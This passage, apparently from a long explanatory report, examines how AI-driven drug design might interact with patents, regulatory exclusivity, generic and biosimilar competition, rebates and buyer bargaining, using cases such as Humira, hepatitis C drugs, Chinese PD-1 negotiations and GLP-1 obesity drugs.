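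Fees limit how many molecules a company can patent. If each patent cost $10,000, separate patents on 100,000 molecules would cost $1 billion. But one patent can cover a family of similar molecules, and AI can draft applications cheaply. There are also reasonable arguments for early patents. Rai cites research showing that they help start-ups raise venture capital, and without a patent, a young company may never be able to afford the tests that would show whether its molecule works.

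The opposite fear is that nobody will pay to test a molecule with a weak patent or none. *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability* (2009), by the legal scholar Benjamin Roin, collects interviews and other evidence that drug companies screen promising molecules for patentability and drop those they can't protect well. A machine-generated list of molecules could therefore keep a useful drug from patients, even if nobody owned it, by making the drug harder to patent and so discouraging companies from testing it.

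Even a strong patent may not last long enough, because its 20-year term keeps running during trials. Suppose two companies each patent a drug three years before starting trials. Trials and review take six years for the first drug, which treats late-stage cancer, and 14 years for the second, which prevents cancer. The first company has 11 years of patent left when it starts selling, and the second has three. If each drug earned $500 million a year, the patents would protect $5.5 billion of income for the treatment and $1.5 billion for the preventive drug, even if the preventive drug saved more lives.

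Eric Budish, Roin and Heidi Williams found this pattern in cancer research. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), as Rai describes it, combined an economic model with data on clinical trials. Companies favoured treatments for late-stage cancer, which need shorter trials, over prevention and treatments for early-stage cancer. The patent time lost during trials may not explain all of this, since investors value later income less anyway. At the 10.5% annual return used in the cost estimates above, income that arrives eight years later is worth less than half as much.

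Cheap design could increase or reduce the patent term a drug has left when it is approved. More will be left if AI shortens the work between filing and approval, but if AI starts a race to file on untested molecules, the patents will be older when trials begin. Early filing could therefore keep rivals away from a molecule but leave its owner too few years of patent-protected sales to justify testing it.

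### Protection without a patent

Regulatory exclusivity avoids several of these problems. For a fixed period, generic manufacturers can't get approval by relying on the original company's trials. The period starts when the original drug is approved, so long trials don't use it up. The exclusivity applies whether a person or a machine designed the molecule, and whether or not the design was obvious. Rivals can still sell different molecules if they pay for their own trials.

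In the United States, regulatory exclusivity for a new small-molecule drug lasts only five years. Insilico first applied for its rentosertib patent in 2019, so the patent should last until about 2039. If the drug won American approval in 2030, it would have about nine years of patent protection left, and an extension for time lost in trials could add up to five more. If a court decided that no human had invented the molecule, and no other patent stood in the way, generics could arrive when the exclusivity ended in 2035.

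In the earlier example of a drug with 12 years of protection, cutting the period to five years would lower the innovator's share of the potential surplus from 23% to 11% and raise the buyers' share from 66% to 83%. But expected profit would also fall by about half. Buyers would gain more from the drugs that companies still developed, but lose those that no longer seemed worth the cost.

Roin therefore proposed a much longer exclusivity period, run by the FDA, for drugs that patents protect poorly. Rai reaches a similar conclusion about a more distant future in which AI does reliable science without human help. She argues that most inventions may not need patents then. Drugs will still need expensive safety tests, and she thinks incentives tied directly to those requirements may work better than patents.

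### Should protection shrink as costs fall?

In Medicines Law & Policy's *Pharmaceutical patents and data exclusivity in an age of AI-driven drug discovery*, the legal adviser Christopher Garrison points out that drug companies have spent decades asking for more protection on the grounds that research was becoming slower, riskier and more expensive. If AI reverses those trends, he argues, governments should scale protection back by the same logic. Otherwise the industry could keep the savings as extra profit.

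The argument is sound in principle, but how far governments could cut protection depends on how much AI saves. At a 5% discount rate, 12 years of steady profit are worth about nine times one year's profit. On the most optimistic reading of the evidence so far, AI lowers the cost of a new drug by 39%. A company would then need only about five and a half times one year's profit to get the same return relative to its costs, and it could earn that in about six and a half years. If AI saved only 10%, the company would need more than ten years.

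The cost of trials is the main reason to expect a smaller saving. Fast followers could also shorten the period in which a company can make money from a drug, even if the law stayed the same. Quinn (2026) warns in *The Patent Disclosure Trap* that AI could weaken the economic basis for discovering new medicines.

Another objection is that the manufacturers' share should not be cut even if AI lowers research costs. Patients would be better off than they are now if the share fell with those costs, on the York economists' assumptions, but they would benefit more if it rose slightly. Garrison's case would be stronger if a shortage of trial places kept companies from responding to higher payments.

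World Trade Organization rules require most members to grant patents for at least 20 years, so governments could more easily shorten regulatory exclusivity or patent extensions. But shorter exclusivity would hurt drugs with weak patents most, and Garrison himself warns that AI-designed drugs could become unpatentable, leaving important research without funding.

He suggests that new forms of protection could depend on how much a company invested instead of how inventive its work was. A drug that cost $300 million to develop might then get a shorter monopoly than one that cost $2 billion. Buyers would get more of the savings from AI, and nobody would need to decide whether a machine was the inventor. The regulator would have to audit research spending, however, and companies would have less reason to make their trials cheaper.

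## Price falls after patents expire

When the last patent on a drug expires, the molecule and the patients who need it stay the same, and the main change is that more companies can sell it. Patent expiry is therefore close to a natural experiment on competition, and economists can compare prices before and after it for hundreds of drugs. They can't tell from these comparisons what a company would have charged if it had faced rivals while its patent was still in force.

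### How the law made copying cheap

Before 1984, a company that wanted to copy a drug in the United States often had to run its own trials to show that the drug was safe and worked. Generics filled only 19% of prescriptions in 1984, according to slides from PhRMA (2026), the brand-name companies' trade group. Congress passed the Hatch-Waxman Act that year. The Act gave brand companies extra protection to encourage new research and gave generic makers a much cheaper route to approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act* (2016) explains.

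The Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Patent Disputes* (2025) and a guide by the law firm Fish & Richardson set out the steps:

1. *Preparation.* A generic maker can develop its copy while the patents are still in force, without the risk of an infringement suit.
2. *Shortened application.* The maker shows the FDA that its product has the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it in the same way. For safety and effectiveness, it relies on the brand company's trials.
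3. *Patent challenge.* The brand company lists its patents in an FDA publication called the Orange Book. The generic maker can wait for each patent to expire, or declare that it is invalid or that the copy doesn't infringe it.
4. *Lawsuit.* The patent holder then has 45 days to sue. If it does, the FDA generally can't approve the copy for 30 months, unless a court rules for the generic maker sooner.
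5. *Head start.* The first company to challenge a listed patent gets 180 days on the market before the FDA will approve other generics.

The head start exists because a successful patent challenge helps every generic maker, so each would otherwise prefer to let another company pay the legal fees. It also means that buyers wait up to six months longer for most of the price fall.

### How far prices fall

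*Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (Conrad and Lutter, 2019), written for the FDA, measured that fall for 181 drug products that got their first generic competitor between 2015 and 2017. It compared the generic price in each later month with the brand's price just before the competitor arrived. The table shows the median result for a drug that cost $100 before generic competition.

| Generic makers | Price the manufacturer received | Price on the pharmacy's invoice |
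|---|---|---|
| 1 | $61 | $70 |
| 2 | $47 | $56 |
| 3 | $32 | $45 |
| 4 | $21 | $27 |
| 5 | $14 | $15 |
| 6 | $6 | $10 |
| 10 or more | $1 | $2 |

The manufacturer's price fell by 39% with one generic maker and by over 95% with six or more. This fits the prediction that the first few rivals make the most difference, but prices fell further than in the Cournot example, where a brand and six generics would charge 75% less than a single seller. This is probably because pharmacists can swap one maker's pill for another's, so the makers have little to compete on except price. Two different patented molecules are harder to swap, so these figures probably overstate how much AI-designed rivals would lower each other's prices.

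Wholesalers account for most of the gap between the two price columns. Conrad and Lutter cite research that put wholesalers' markup at 19% on generics and 1% on brand drugs. At those rates, a wholesaler makes $1 on the brand drug at $100 and almost $9 on the generic at $47, so it earns more from the generic until many more manufacturers enter the market.

The largest price falls were the least common. In 61% of the monthly observations, a drug had only one or two generic makers, and the median fall across the sample was 60%. The study followed each drug for at most three years, so some may have attracted more makers later. The price data also exclude the rebates that brand companies pay to pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs). If a brand was already giving large rebates, the drug's real price fell by less than the table shows.

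Drugs with few patients attract few generic sellers. ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, found that 60% of the generic drugs it studied had fewer than 5,000 users a month, and these had about three sellers each. Drugs with at least 15,000 users a month had close to ten. According to FDA figures, prices fall by 68% with about three sellers and by 99% with close to ten.

In the earlier example of a drug with 12 years of protection, buyers got 66% of the potential surplus because the price fell to the cost of production as soon as protection ended. If the price fell by only 68%, buyers would get 50%, and the companies selling the drug after expiry would get about 15%. So if AI leads to more treatments for small groups of patients, buyers may get less of the value from each one, even in the long run.

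Generic copies have a very large effect across the whole market. They filled 89% of American prescriptions in 2025 but accounted for 11.6% of drug spending, according to the *2026 U.S. Generic & Biosimilar Medicines Savings Report* (2026) from the AAM, the generic makers' trade body. The report's totals work out to about $27 per generic prescription and $1,660 per brand prescription. Rebates probably make the true brand figure lower, and many brand drugs treat rarer or more serious diseases, so the gap isn't entirely due to competition.

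### Paying rivals to wait

A brand company can sometimes make more money by paying a challenger to stay out of the market than by competing with it. In the Cournot example, a second seller reduces the first company's profit by 1,389 a year but earns only 1,111 itself. A yearly payment of 1,250 would leave both companies better off, while buyers would lose 972 of consumer surplus. The 180-day head start can make such a deal more effective, because later challengers may have to wait until the first one has used it.

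Solvay, which sold the testosterone gel AndroGel, made deals of this kind in 2006. It agreed to pay one challenger, Watson Pharmaceuticals, an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, and Watson agreed to keep its copy off the market until 2015. The companies said the money was for other services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such payments can violate antitrust law, leaving lower courts to judge each deal. The FTC had estimated that such deals cost American buyers $3.5 billion a year. Since the ruling, simple cash payments have become rarer, but a brand company can compensate a challenger in other ways, such as by promising not to sell a generic version of its own drug during the challenger's head start.

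### Humira in Europe and the United States

Humira is AbbVie's brand of adalimumab, an antibody for rheumatoid arthritis and other inflammatory diseases. It was the world's best-selling medicine in 2017, with sales of more than $18 billion. Biosimilars went on sale in Europe on 16 October 2018. The FDA had approved the first one in 2016, but patent litigation and agreements between the companies kept all of them off the US market until 2023 (Schedler, Saqib and colleagues, 2026, *Adalimumab biosimilar uptake among dermatologists in Medicare Part D through 2023*).

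A campaign group told BioPharma Dive that AbbVie had filed more than three times as many patent applications on Humira in the United States as in Europe. Critics call such a collection of overlapping patents a "patent thicket". It works partly because a rival's chance of defeating every patent falls as the number of patents grows. If a rival would infringe ten patents and has an even, independent chance of defeating each one, its chance of defeating all ten is about one in 1,000.

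Most rivals settled instead. Amgen agreed to wait until 2023 and then pay AbbVie royalties on its American sales, according to *AbbVie, Amgen settlement sets Humira U.S. biosimilar launch for 2023*. GaBI Online's *AbbVie makes more deals delaying adalimumab biosimilars in the US* reported that Patients For Affordable Drugs, an advocacy group, called the settlements pay-for-delay deals. In such deals the patent holder usually pays the rival, but here the royalties went from the rival to AbbVie. In 2022, a federal appeals court rejected an antitrust case over the patents and settlements.

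Humira's prices in Europe and the United States quickly moved apart after biosimilars launched in Europe. Two weeks after the launch, AbbVie reported discounts of 10% to 80%, with the deepest in Nordic countries, where one supplier wins the whole market (Brennan (2018), in *AbbVie Sees 80% Discounts in Nordic Market With New Humira Biosimilars*). An analyst estimated that Humira cost less than 5% of the brand price to make, so AbbVie could still profit at an 80% discount. In the United States, AbbVie had raised the price by 9.7% that year, according to the Center for Biosimilars.

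Infliximab, another antibody for similar diseases, already had biosimilar rivals in the United States. *Cost and Access Changes Appreciated with TNFa Inhibitor Biosimilars* (Visingardi and Sherwood, 2025) compared what Medicare, the public programme for older Americans, paid for Humira and infliximab between 2017 and 2021. The cost per unit rose by 72% for Humira and fell by 53% for branded infliximab. Two drugs are a small sample, but the comparison is more useful than most because they treat many of the same patients.

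Biosimilars of Humira reached the American market in 2023 and at first hardly sold. Scrip's *Humira Horsepower* reported that Humira still had 98% of the market by volume nine months after the first launch. But AbbVie had kept its customers by cutting its price. Blackburn and Stomberg, of the economic consultancy NERA, estimate that Humira's net price per prescription fell by more than half between 2022 and 2024. AbbVie's American sales of the drug were over $18 billion in 2022, so a price cut of that size would have saved buyers about $9 billion that year. A biosimilar's market share is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps buyers.

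### Who keeps the savings

The three largest pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) handle about 80% of American prescriptions, and each decides which drugs its insurers will cover. A PBM may keep part of the rebate it negotiates, so a drug with a high list price and a large rebate can earn it more than a cheap drug with no rebate.

The table gives an invented example. The brand-name drug has a list price of $100, and its manufacturer pays a $60 rebate, of which the PBM keeps $6. A biosimilar costs $30 with no rebate. The patient pays 20% of the list price. In the last column, the PBM buys the biosimilar from the manufacturer for $15 and sells it under its own label.

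| | Brand with rebate | Biosimilar | Biosimilar under the PBM's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient pays | $20 | $6 | $6 |
| Insurer pays, after the rebate | $26 | $24 | $24 |
| PBM keeps | $6 | $0 | $15 |
| Manufacturer receives | $40 | $30 | $15 |

Total spending falls from $46 to $30 when the patient switches to the biosimilar, but the insurer saves only $2, so it has little reason to insist on the switch. The PBM loses $6 unless it can sell the biosimilar itself.

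The American market for adalimumab changed when pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) started dropping the original brand, Humira, from their lists of covered drugs. In April 2024, CVS Caremark removed it from its main commercial lists in favour of products that included Hyrimoz, a biosimilar that Caremark's parent company sells through its subsidiary Cordavis. Hyrimoz rose from 1% of adalimumab claims to 14% in a month, according to IQVIA's *Gain high value access and increase the profitability of your brands* (2024), which says the PBM probably shares in the sales. *Payer-Driven Adalimumab Biosimilar Switches Cut Patients' Copay Aid* (Jeremias, 2026) reports that the other two large PBMs have since adopted private labels too.

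Biosimilars' measured share of the adalimumab market had risen to 60% by February 2026, partly because Samsung Bioepis (2026), a biosimilar maker that tracks the market, had begun to count one pharmacy benefit manager's private label. AbbVie's American revenue from Humira, its brand of adalimumab, was $425 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Biosimilars cut into Humira sales and offer savings on costly medicines* (Salvador, 2026). At that rate, its yearly American revenue from the drug would be more than 90% below the 2022 level.

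The contracts between PBMs and biosimilar makers are confidential, so it is much harder to find out who got the money that AbbVie lost. The drug itself can be very cheap. In February, a smaller PBM, MedImpact, offered an adalimumab biosimilar at 5% of the brand's cost (Wallace 2026, *How Low Can You Go?*). There is better evidence about who gets the money from expensive generics. The FTC reported in January 2025 that pharmacies owned by the three largest PBMs had taken in $7.3 billion more than the estimated cost of the specialty generics they dispensed between 2017 and 2022.

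Some patients may pay more after switching to a biosimilar. AbbVie offers Humira patients with private insurance up to $14,000 a year towards their share of the bill. Jeremias reports limits of about $1,200 to $3,000 for the biosimilar programmes that publish one. In the invented example, a patient whose $20 share was covered in full by the brand's manufacturer would pay $6 more after switching, even though the biosimilar costs the system $16 less.

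### Other biosimilars

Humira was an unusually slow case. Samsung Bioepis (2026) reported that average prices fell by 52% within five years of the first biosimilar launch, and by up to 77% in older markets. The US health department estimated that 2023 spending on eight biological drugs that clinics mostly give to Medicare patients was about 62% lower than it would have been without competition. In *Opportunities Remain as US Biosimilar Adoption Advances* (McCormick, 2026), the health economist James Chambers says that 55% of insurers' policies made patients try the original drug before a biosimilar in 2017, compared with 6% by 2025.

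Government purchasing can speed up the fall. Denmark required patients on infliximab to switch to a biosimilar in 2015 and 2016, and its costs for the drug fell by 69%, according to *Analysis of the use of monoclonal antibodies*. But biosimilar use varies widely across Europe. *Biosimilar uptake policies in Europe* reports that in 2024 biosimilars had more than half of the market in Norway and Italy and less than 10% in Greece.

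Even a 60% fall after several years is smaller than the price drop for most small-molecule drugs once four companies sell generics. The difference matters for the abundance claim because biological drugs made up about 5% of American prescriptions in 2024 but 51% of drug spending. Rentosertib and zasocitinib are both small molecules, so companies could eventually sell ordinary generic versions of them. AI-designed antibodies would probably stay expensive for longer.

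### When prices fall too far

A very low price can leave a market with too few manufacturers. Injectable drugs have to be sterile, and a plant that makes them costs a lot to run properly, however little it sells. Suppose that cost is $10 million a year, hospitals need five million vials a year, and competition has pushed the price to $3 a vial above the cost of materials. The drug then brings in $15 million a year after materials, which is enough to support one plant but not two. If the remaining plant has to close, nobody can replace it quickly.

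Something close to this happened with cisplatin, a decades-old cancer drug. Intas, an Indian company, made about half of the American supply at a plant in Gujarat. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found serious quality control failures and bags of shredded records there, and Intas stopped production. The FDA declared a shortage in February 2023. Doctors turned to a related drug, carboplatin, which soon ran short too. When the National Comprehensive Cancer Network surveyed 27 American cancer centres that May, 93% were short of carboplatin and 70% were short of cisplatin. The FDA allowed imports of cisplatin from a Chinese manufacturer it had not approved to sell the drug in the United States. The cisplatin shortage lasted until June 2024.

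Ingredient supply is another risk. American generics depend heavily on factories in India and China, and Indian drug makers buy many of their chemicals from China. Several sellers of a drug may therefore rely on the same plant without their customers knowing.

Generic makers, who would benefit from higher prices, warn in the AAM's *2025 Savings Report* (2025) that price deflation raises the likelihood of shortages. Independent economists Ernst Berndt, Rena Conti and Stephen Murphy reported in 2017 that fewer companies were entering generic markets and that prices had begun to rise, according to Mezher's *Report Highlights Cracks in the Market for Generic Competition* (2017). Higher prices alone might not have prevented the cisplatin shortage, because hospitals can't easily tell which plants are reliable and so tend to buy from the cheapest. A contract that paid extra for a second plant or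 a reserve stock would address unreliable supply more directly.

### What a new competitor still has to pay for

Generic makers sell at very low prices partly because they skip the search for the molecule and the trials. Bringing a generic to market usually costs a few million dollars. A biosimilar often costs more than $100 million, because its maker has to develop a process using living cells and show that the result matches the original. Companies don't always think developing one is worth the money. *Bridging the Divide* (Tichy, 2026) found that only four of 23 biological drugs due to lose US patent protection between 2025 and 2029 had biosimilars in development, although more than half had US sales above $250 million in 2024.

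The FDA is trying to lower the cost of getting biosimilars approved. In October 2025 it proposed that makers should no longer routinely need a trial comparing how well the biosimilar and the original drug work. In March 2026 it proposed cutting some of the remaining tests in people, which it thinks could save about $20 million. If the number of biosimilars rises over the next few years, that will be good evidence that the cost of approval was holding them back.

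A company that uses AI to design a rival to an existing drug has to run its own trials, unlike a generic maker. One pass through all three phases costs about $117 million on the lower of the earlier estimates, even if nothing fails. Developing a biosimilar costs a similar amount, so biosimilars are probably a better guide than generics to how many such rivals will appear. They are less useful for predicting prices than for predicting the number of rivals, because the AI-designed drug would have its own patent and doctors could not treat it and the existing drug as the same product.

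## Competition between patented drugs and bargaining by large buyers

Cheap design should produce more rival drugs for the same disease while the first is still under patent. Such rivals have already appeared, mostly without AI, for hepatitis C, cancer and obesity. In each market, how far prices fell depended heavily on who was buying.

### Hepatitis C in the United States

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly damages the liver, often over 20 to 30 years. The older drugs cured 40% to 65% of patients, had harsh side effects and took up to 48 weeks. At the end of 2013 Gilead launched Sovaldi, the first of a group of pills that now cure about 95% of patients in 8 to 12 weeks. Gilead charged $84,000 for a 12-week course.

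Pharmasset, the drug's developer, had expected to charge $36,000 before Gilead bought the company, according to PBS's *Maker of $1,000 hepatitis C pill was focused on profits, not patients*. The Senate Finance Committee spent 18 months investigating the price. Gilead's documents showed that the cost of buying Pharmasset and finishing the research was not a key consideration in setting the price, as the theory of sunk costs predicts. Gilead aimed to maximize revenue, although its own analysis showed that a lower price would allow more people to be treated.

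At least 27 state programmes in Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, limited the hepatitis C drug Sovaldi to the sickest patients. Senator Wyden's office (2015) reported that Medicaid spent $1.3 billion on the drug in 2014, before rebates, and treated less than 2.4% of the roughly 700,000 members who had the disease.

The drug was good value even at this price. *Analysis of prescription drugs for the treatment of hepatitis C* (Silseth and Shaw, 2021), which Gilead commissioned, cites an estimate that using Harvoni, Gilead's follow-on pill, to treat everyone would cost about $19,000 per QALY at the list price. If a QALY is worth $100,000, buyers would gain about $81,000 from each one. The people who went untreated bore the main loss.

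| Year | Drug | Maker | List price of a course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Sovaldi | Gilead | $84,000 |
| 2014 | Harvoni | Gilead | $94,500 |
| 2014 | Viekira Pak | AbbVie | $83,319 |
| 2016 | Zepatier | Merck | $54,600 |
| 2016 | Epclusa | Gilead | $74,760 |
| 2017 | Mavyret | AbbVie | $26,400 |
| 2018 | Unbranded Epclusa | Gilead | $24,000 |

(Mavyret's course lasts eight weeks and the others twelve.)

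The FDA approved AbbVie's Viekira Pak on 19 December 2014, and AbbVie priced it just below Gilead's drugs. Three days later Express Scripts, the largest American pharmacy benefit manager, announced that it would prefer Viekira Pak in return for a large discount. It dropped Gilead's Harvoni and paid about $51,000 to $66,000 a course, according to *Price and affordability of direct-acting antiviral regimens for hepatitis C virus*. Gilead quickly signed its own deals with other large buyers. The average discount rose from 22% in 2014 to 46% in 2015, as HCV Guidelines' *Overview of Cost, Reimbursement, and Cost-Effectiveness Considerations for Hepatitis C Treatment Regimens* reports. The arrival of a second seller had barely changed the price, which fell when a large buyer used AbbVie's drug as leverage against Gilead.

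The 2017 list price of AbbVie's Mavyret was more than 70% below that of Gilead's Harvoni. Hep, a magazine for patients, reported that it was only about 15% below what insurers were already paying for Gilead's drugs after discounts, so AbbVie had mostly made an existing discount public. On Silseth and Shaw's figures, the average net cost of a day's treatment fell from $899 in 2014 to $201 in mid-2020, when a course cost roughly $11,500 to $17,000.

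### Why rebates don't always widen access

A rebate contract usually pays an insurer or benefit manager for choosing one drug over another, and need not require the insurer to treat more people. At a 46% discount, a budget that once bought 1,000 courses of Sovaldi would buy about 1,850, but the insurer could also treat the same 1,000 people and keep the savings. But Gilead offered Medicaid programmes an extra rebate of about 10% if they lifted all their restrictions. Only five states reached agreements, because treating everyone at 10% off would still have cost far more than treating a few at full price.

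Insurers also had a weak financial reason to cure people early. Most of the savings from a cure come years later, when the patient may have changed jobs or moved to Medicare. For Medicaid, the Congressional Budget Office (2024) estimated that doubling the treatment rate at its peak would cost the federal government $4 billion over ten years and save $7 billion in other care, mostly in the second five years. Neither figure includes the cost of finding the patients.

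Federal rules can also discourage discounts. *Estimated Changes in Manufacturer and Health Care Organization Revenue* explains that a manufacturer has to give Medicaid the best price it offers any commercial buyer. A very deep discount for one insurer can therefore cost the company money across all of Medicaid.

Even a large fall in net prices did not lead to mass treatment. About 115,000 Americans received treatment in 2019, when at least 2.4 million had the disease. States have since dropped most of their restrictions, but up to 40% of infected people don't know they have the virus, and many others are hard to reach.

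### Subscriptions and Egypt's programme

Some states tried *subscriptions*, in which the state pays a fixed amount for as much of a drug as it needs. If a state pays $60 million a year, the drug costs $20,000 per patient when it treats 3,000 people and $10,000 when it treats 6,000. Treating one more patient adds nothing to the state's drug bill, so it has no financial reason to ration the drug, and the company still knows what it will earn.

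Louisiana and Washington began subscriptions in 2019. The number of people treated in Louisiana rose by 450% in the first quarter and then dropped steadily. Washington's subscription did not reverse an existing decline in the number treated. The pandemic interfered with both programmes. Neither had enough money for outreach, and a zero price for each additional course helps only if someone finds more patients to treat.

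Egypt did find them. It had one of the world's highest infection rates, largely because an earlier campaign against another disease had used unsterilised needles. *Gamal Shiha* (2024), Gary Humphreys's interview with a liver specialist who helped negotiate with Gilead, describes the programme. In 2014 Gilead agreed to sell sofosbuvir, the drug in Sovaldi, for $900 a course. Local companies then began making it, and competition cut the price to about $84, a thousandth of the American list price. Egypt has tested more than 60 million people and treated over 4 million. New infections fell from 300 per 100,000 people in 2014 to 9 in 2022.

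Shiha credits licences that Gilead gave to local manufacturers. *Pathways to ensure universal and affordable access to hepatitis C treatment* emphasises that Egypt had rejected the patent applications on sofosbuvir, which made local copies legal. Both probably mattered, because a company has more reason to grant a licence when it can't stop the copying. When the price was $900, Egypt still restricted treatment to certain groups, including people with advanced liver damage, and had long waiting lists. The second price cut, which came from generic competition rather than rival patented drugs, made treatment for everyone affordable.

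### PD-1 drugs in China

PD-1 is a protein on immune cells that tumours can exploit to avoid attack. Antibodies that block it have transformed the treatment of several cancers. By 2022 China had approved ten of them, including pembrolizumab (sold as Keytruda) and nivolumab, both from American companies.

China's National Healthcare Security Administration negotiates drug prices for a public insurance system that covers more than 95% of the population. It offers drugmakers a place on the national reimbursement list in exchange for a lower price. The makers of four Chinese-developed PD-1 drugs accepted this offer between 2019 and 2022. The table combines prices from *Availability and Affordability of Oncology Drugs in 2012-2021* with the December 2020 negotiated prices that *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Pembrolizumab Plus Pemetrexed and Platinum Versus Chemotherapy Alone* reports for three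 of the drugs.

| Drug | Yearly cost before the deal | Yearly cost after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camrelizumab | $53,000 | $7,700 | 85% |
| Tislelizumab | $57,000 | $11,500 | 80% |
| Toripalimab | $29,000 | $8,400 | 71% |

To protect its prices elsewhere, pembrolizumab's maker did not cut the price, and the drug stayed off the list. It cost about $96,000 a year in China and $173,000 in the United States.

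Comparing these prices roughly separates the causes. Pembrolizumab cost $173,000 in America and $96,000 in China. The three Chinese rivals already cost $29,000 to $57,000 before they reached a deal, and the deals cut their prices to about $8,000 to $11,000, the largest drop in percentage terms. But the drops aren't independent, because companies may have set high opening prices expecting to have to cut them. Assistance programmes also meant that some patients never paid the full price.

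Yi, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of changes in price, volume and expenditure of PD-1 drugs*, followed monthly purchases at nearly 700 Chinese hospitals. Prices dropped sharply when each agreement took effect and otherwise stayed fairly stable. Purchases, measured in doses rather than patients, rose significantly for three of the four drugs after the first negotiation. Yi and colleagues credit the negotiations and argue that there was little competition, since most similar drugs were still in trials. They probably understate how much rival drugs contributed. The government could refuse pembrolizumab because patients had other PD-1 drugs, but refusing the only drug of its kind would have been much harder.

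The same drugs also show that competition does little to lower prices without a strong buyer. By 2021, the United States had seven PD-1 or closely related drugs, priced from $96,000 to $192,000 a year. They were not perfect substitutes, because the FDA had approved them for different cancers. But Medicare generally pays for whichever approved drug a doctor chooses, so a company may gain few patients by cutting its price.

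| | Buyers are divided, or cover every drug | One buyer can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| One main seller | Hepatitis C in the US, 2014: average discount of 22% | Hepatitis C in Egypt, 2014: $900 a course |
| Several sellers | PD-1 drugs in the US: $96,000 to $192,000 a year | PD-1 drugs in China: about $8,000 to $11,000 a year |

Egypt and China are poorer than the United States, so companies would have charged less there anyway. Even so, the pattern makes economic sense. Suppose two equally good drugs each cost $1,000 to make, and buyers value treatment at $50,000. If insurers cover both at any price, both companies can charge close to $50,000. If one buyer will cover only the cheaper drug, each company has a reason to undercut the other until the price approaches $1,000.

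### What the rivals had to spend

At first, lower prices did not always reduce revenue for the makers of PD-1 drugs. When camrelizumab joined China's list, the hospitals that Yi and colleagues studied bought enough more of it to raise monthly spending by 11 million yuan. Spending on toripalimab fell by 5 million. After sintilimab's second negotiation, hospitals bought more of it but spent 27 million yuan less a month, which shows that repeated negotiations can reduce a company's revenue even when more patients use its drug.

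The makers had also duplicated a lot of research. Taking one drug through human trials costs about $117 million by the lower American estimate used earlier, so ten would cost nearly $1.2 billion. Trials are cheaper in China, but most of these companies ran separate trials for several cancers. Much of this research served mainly to take sales from rivals. In 2021 China's regulator told developers to test new cancer drugs against the best available treatment, partly to discourage near-copies. But without some duplication, the government would have had only one seller to buy from.

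Every rival in the hepatitis C, PD-1 and obesity markets had to pay for full trials. Their history shows what can happen to prices once approved rivals exist, but not how many more there would be if design were free. Cheaper design would not have helped Eli Lilly sell sintilimab in the United States, because the drug already existed. Lilly planned to charge about 40% less than its rivals, but in 2022 the FDA turned the drug down because the main trial had enrolled patients only in China, and recommended another trial.

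### Obesity drugs

Semaglutide and tirzepatide mimic gut hormones that control appetite and blood sugar. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity. Lilly sells tirzepatide as Mounjaro and Zepbound. People often call both "GLP-1 drugs", after one of the hormones. In a November 2025 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, about one adult in eight reported taking such a drug.

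Novo Nordisk and Lilly did not start a price war at first, because neither could make enough of its drug. The FDA listed Novo's semaglutide as in shortage from 2022 until February 2025, and Lilly's tirzepatide for most of that time. A company that can sell everything its factories produce gains nothing by cutting its price. Lilly said in early 2025 that it had committed more than $50 billion to American factories since 2020. In 2024, the foundation-owned company that controls Novo bought Catalent, a contract manufacturer, for $16.5 billion, and Novo took over three of its plants. Catalent's former owners were therefore among those who gained from the shortage.

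Prices fell as supply grew. Wegovy's list price was about $1,350 a month, but in March 2025 Novo began selling it for $499 to patients who paid cash, and in November it cut that to $349. Lilly made similar offers. It is hard to say how much of the drop came from rivalry between the two companies, because pharmacies had also been selling much cheaper copies, which American law allows during a shortage.

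In November 2025 both companies agreed to charge Medicare and Medicaid $245 a month for their main drugs and to lower cash prices further. In return, the government gave them relief from tariffs, and Medicare agreed to start covering the drugs for some people with obesity. As in China, the companies accepted a lower price to reach more patients.

So far, the bargain has worked out better for Eli Lilly than for Novo Nordisk. *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (Eli Lilly, 2026) puts revenue at $24.4 billion, up 39% on a year earlier, mainly because of Mounjaro and Zepbound. About $900 million of benefits also helped. BioPharma Dive's *Earnings roundup* (2026) reported that the results had calmed worries about falling prices "for now". Novo's obesity drug sales also grew 22%, but lower prices offset some of the growth in volume, according to EconoTimes'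 *Novo Nordisk Raises 2026 Outlook as Obesity Sales Climb 22%* (2026). Novo expected its total adjusted sales for the year to rise or fall by no more than 2%. After a price cut from $499 to $349, a company must sell 43% more units to keep its revenue level.

Patent expiry has had a much larger effect on price. Semaglutide's main patent expired in India, China and Brazil in March 2026. *The GLP-1 Patent Split* (Jomard, 2026) reports that more than 50 generic versions were ready in India, where the lowest dose now costs around $15, compared with over $1,000 in the United States. American patients will wait until at least 2031 for generics. In China, where Novo already faced local competition, it cut the price of Wegovy's highest doses by roughly half before the patent expired.

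In Canada, Novo had let its semaglutide patent lapse years earlier by not paying a maintenance fee of a few hundred dollars, and only regulatory exclusivity kept copies out until January 2026. Canada had approved three generics by the end of June, including the first for weight loss (The Canadian Press, *Canada approves first generic semaglutide injection for weight loss*, 2026), and it approved another from Aspen in July, according to Reuters. Brazil authorised a version from the Indian company Dr. Reddy's in November (BioSpectrum India).

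Even a price of $15 does not guarantee access. Verma (2026), in *Why generic obesity drugs are unlikely to help those who need them*, argues that poorer countries carry more of the burden of metabolic disease but may still struggle to get the drugs to patients. Patients with a long-term condition also have to be able to afford the drug every month.

### Medicare starts to negotiate

The 2003 law that created Medicare's prescription drug benefit barred the government from negotiating prices. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 made an exception for some expensive drugs that have been on sale for years without a generic or biosimilar rival. A company that refuses to take part faces a heavy tax on the drug's sales, unless it withdraws all its products from Medicare and Medicaid.

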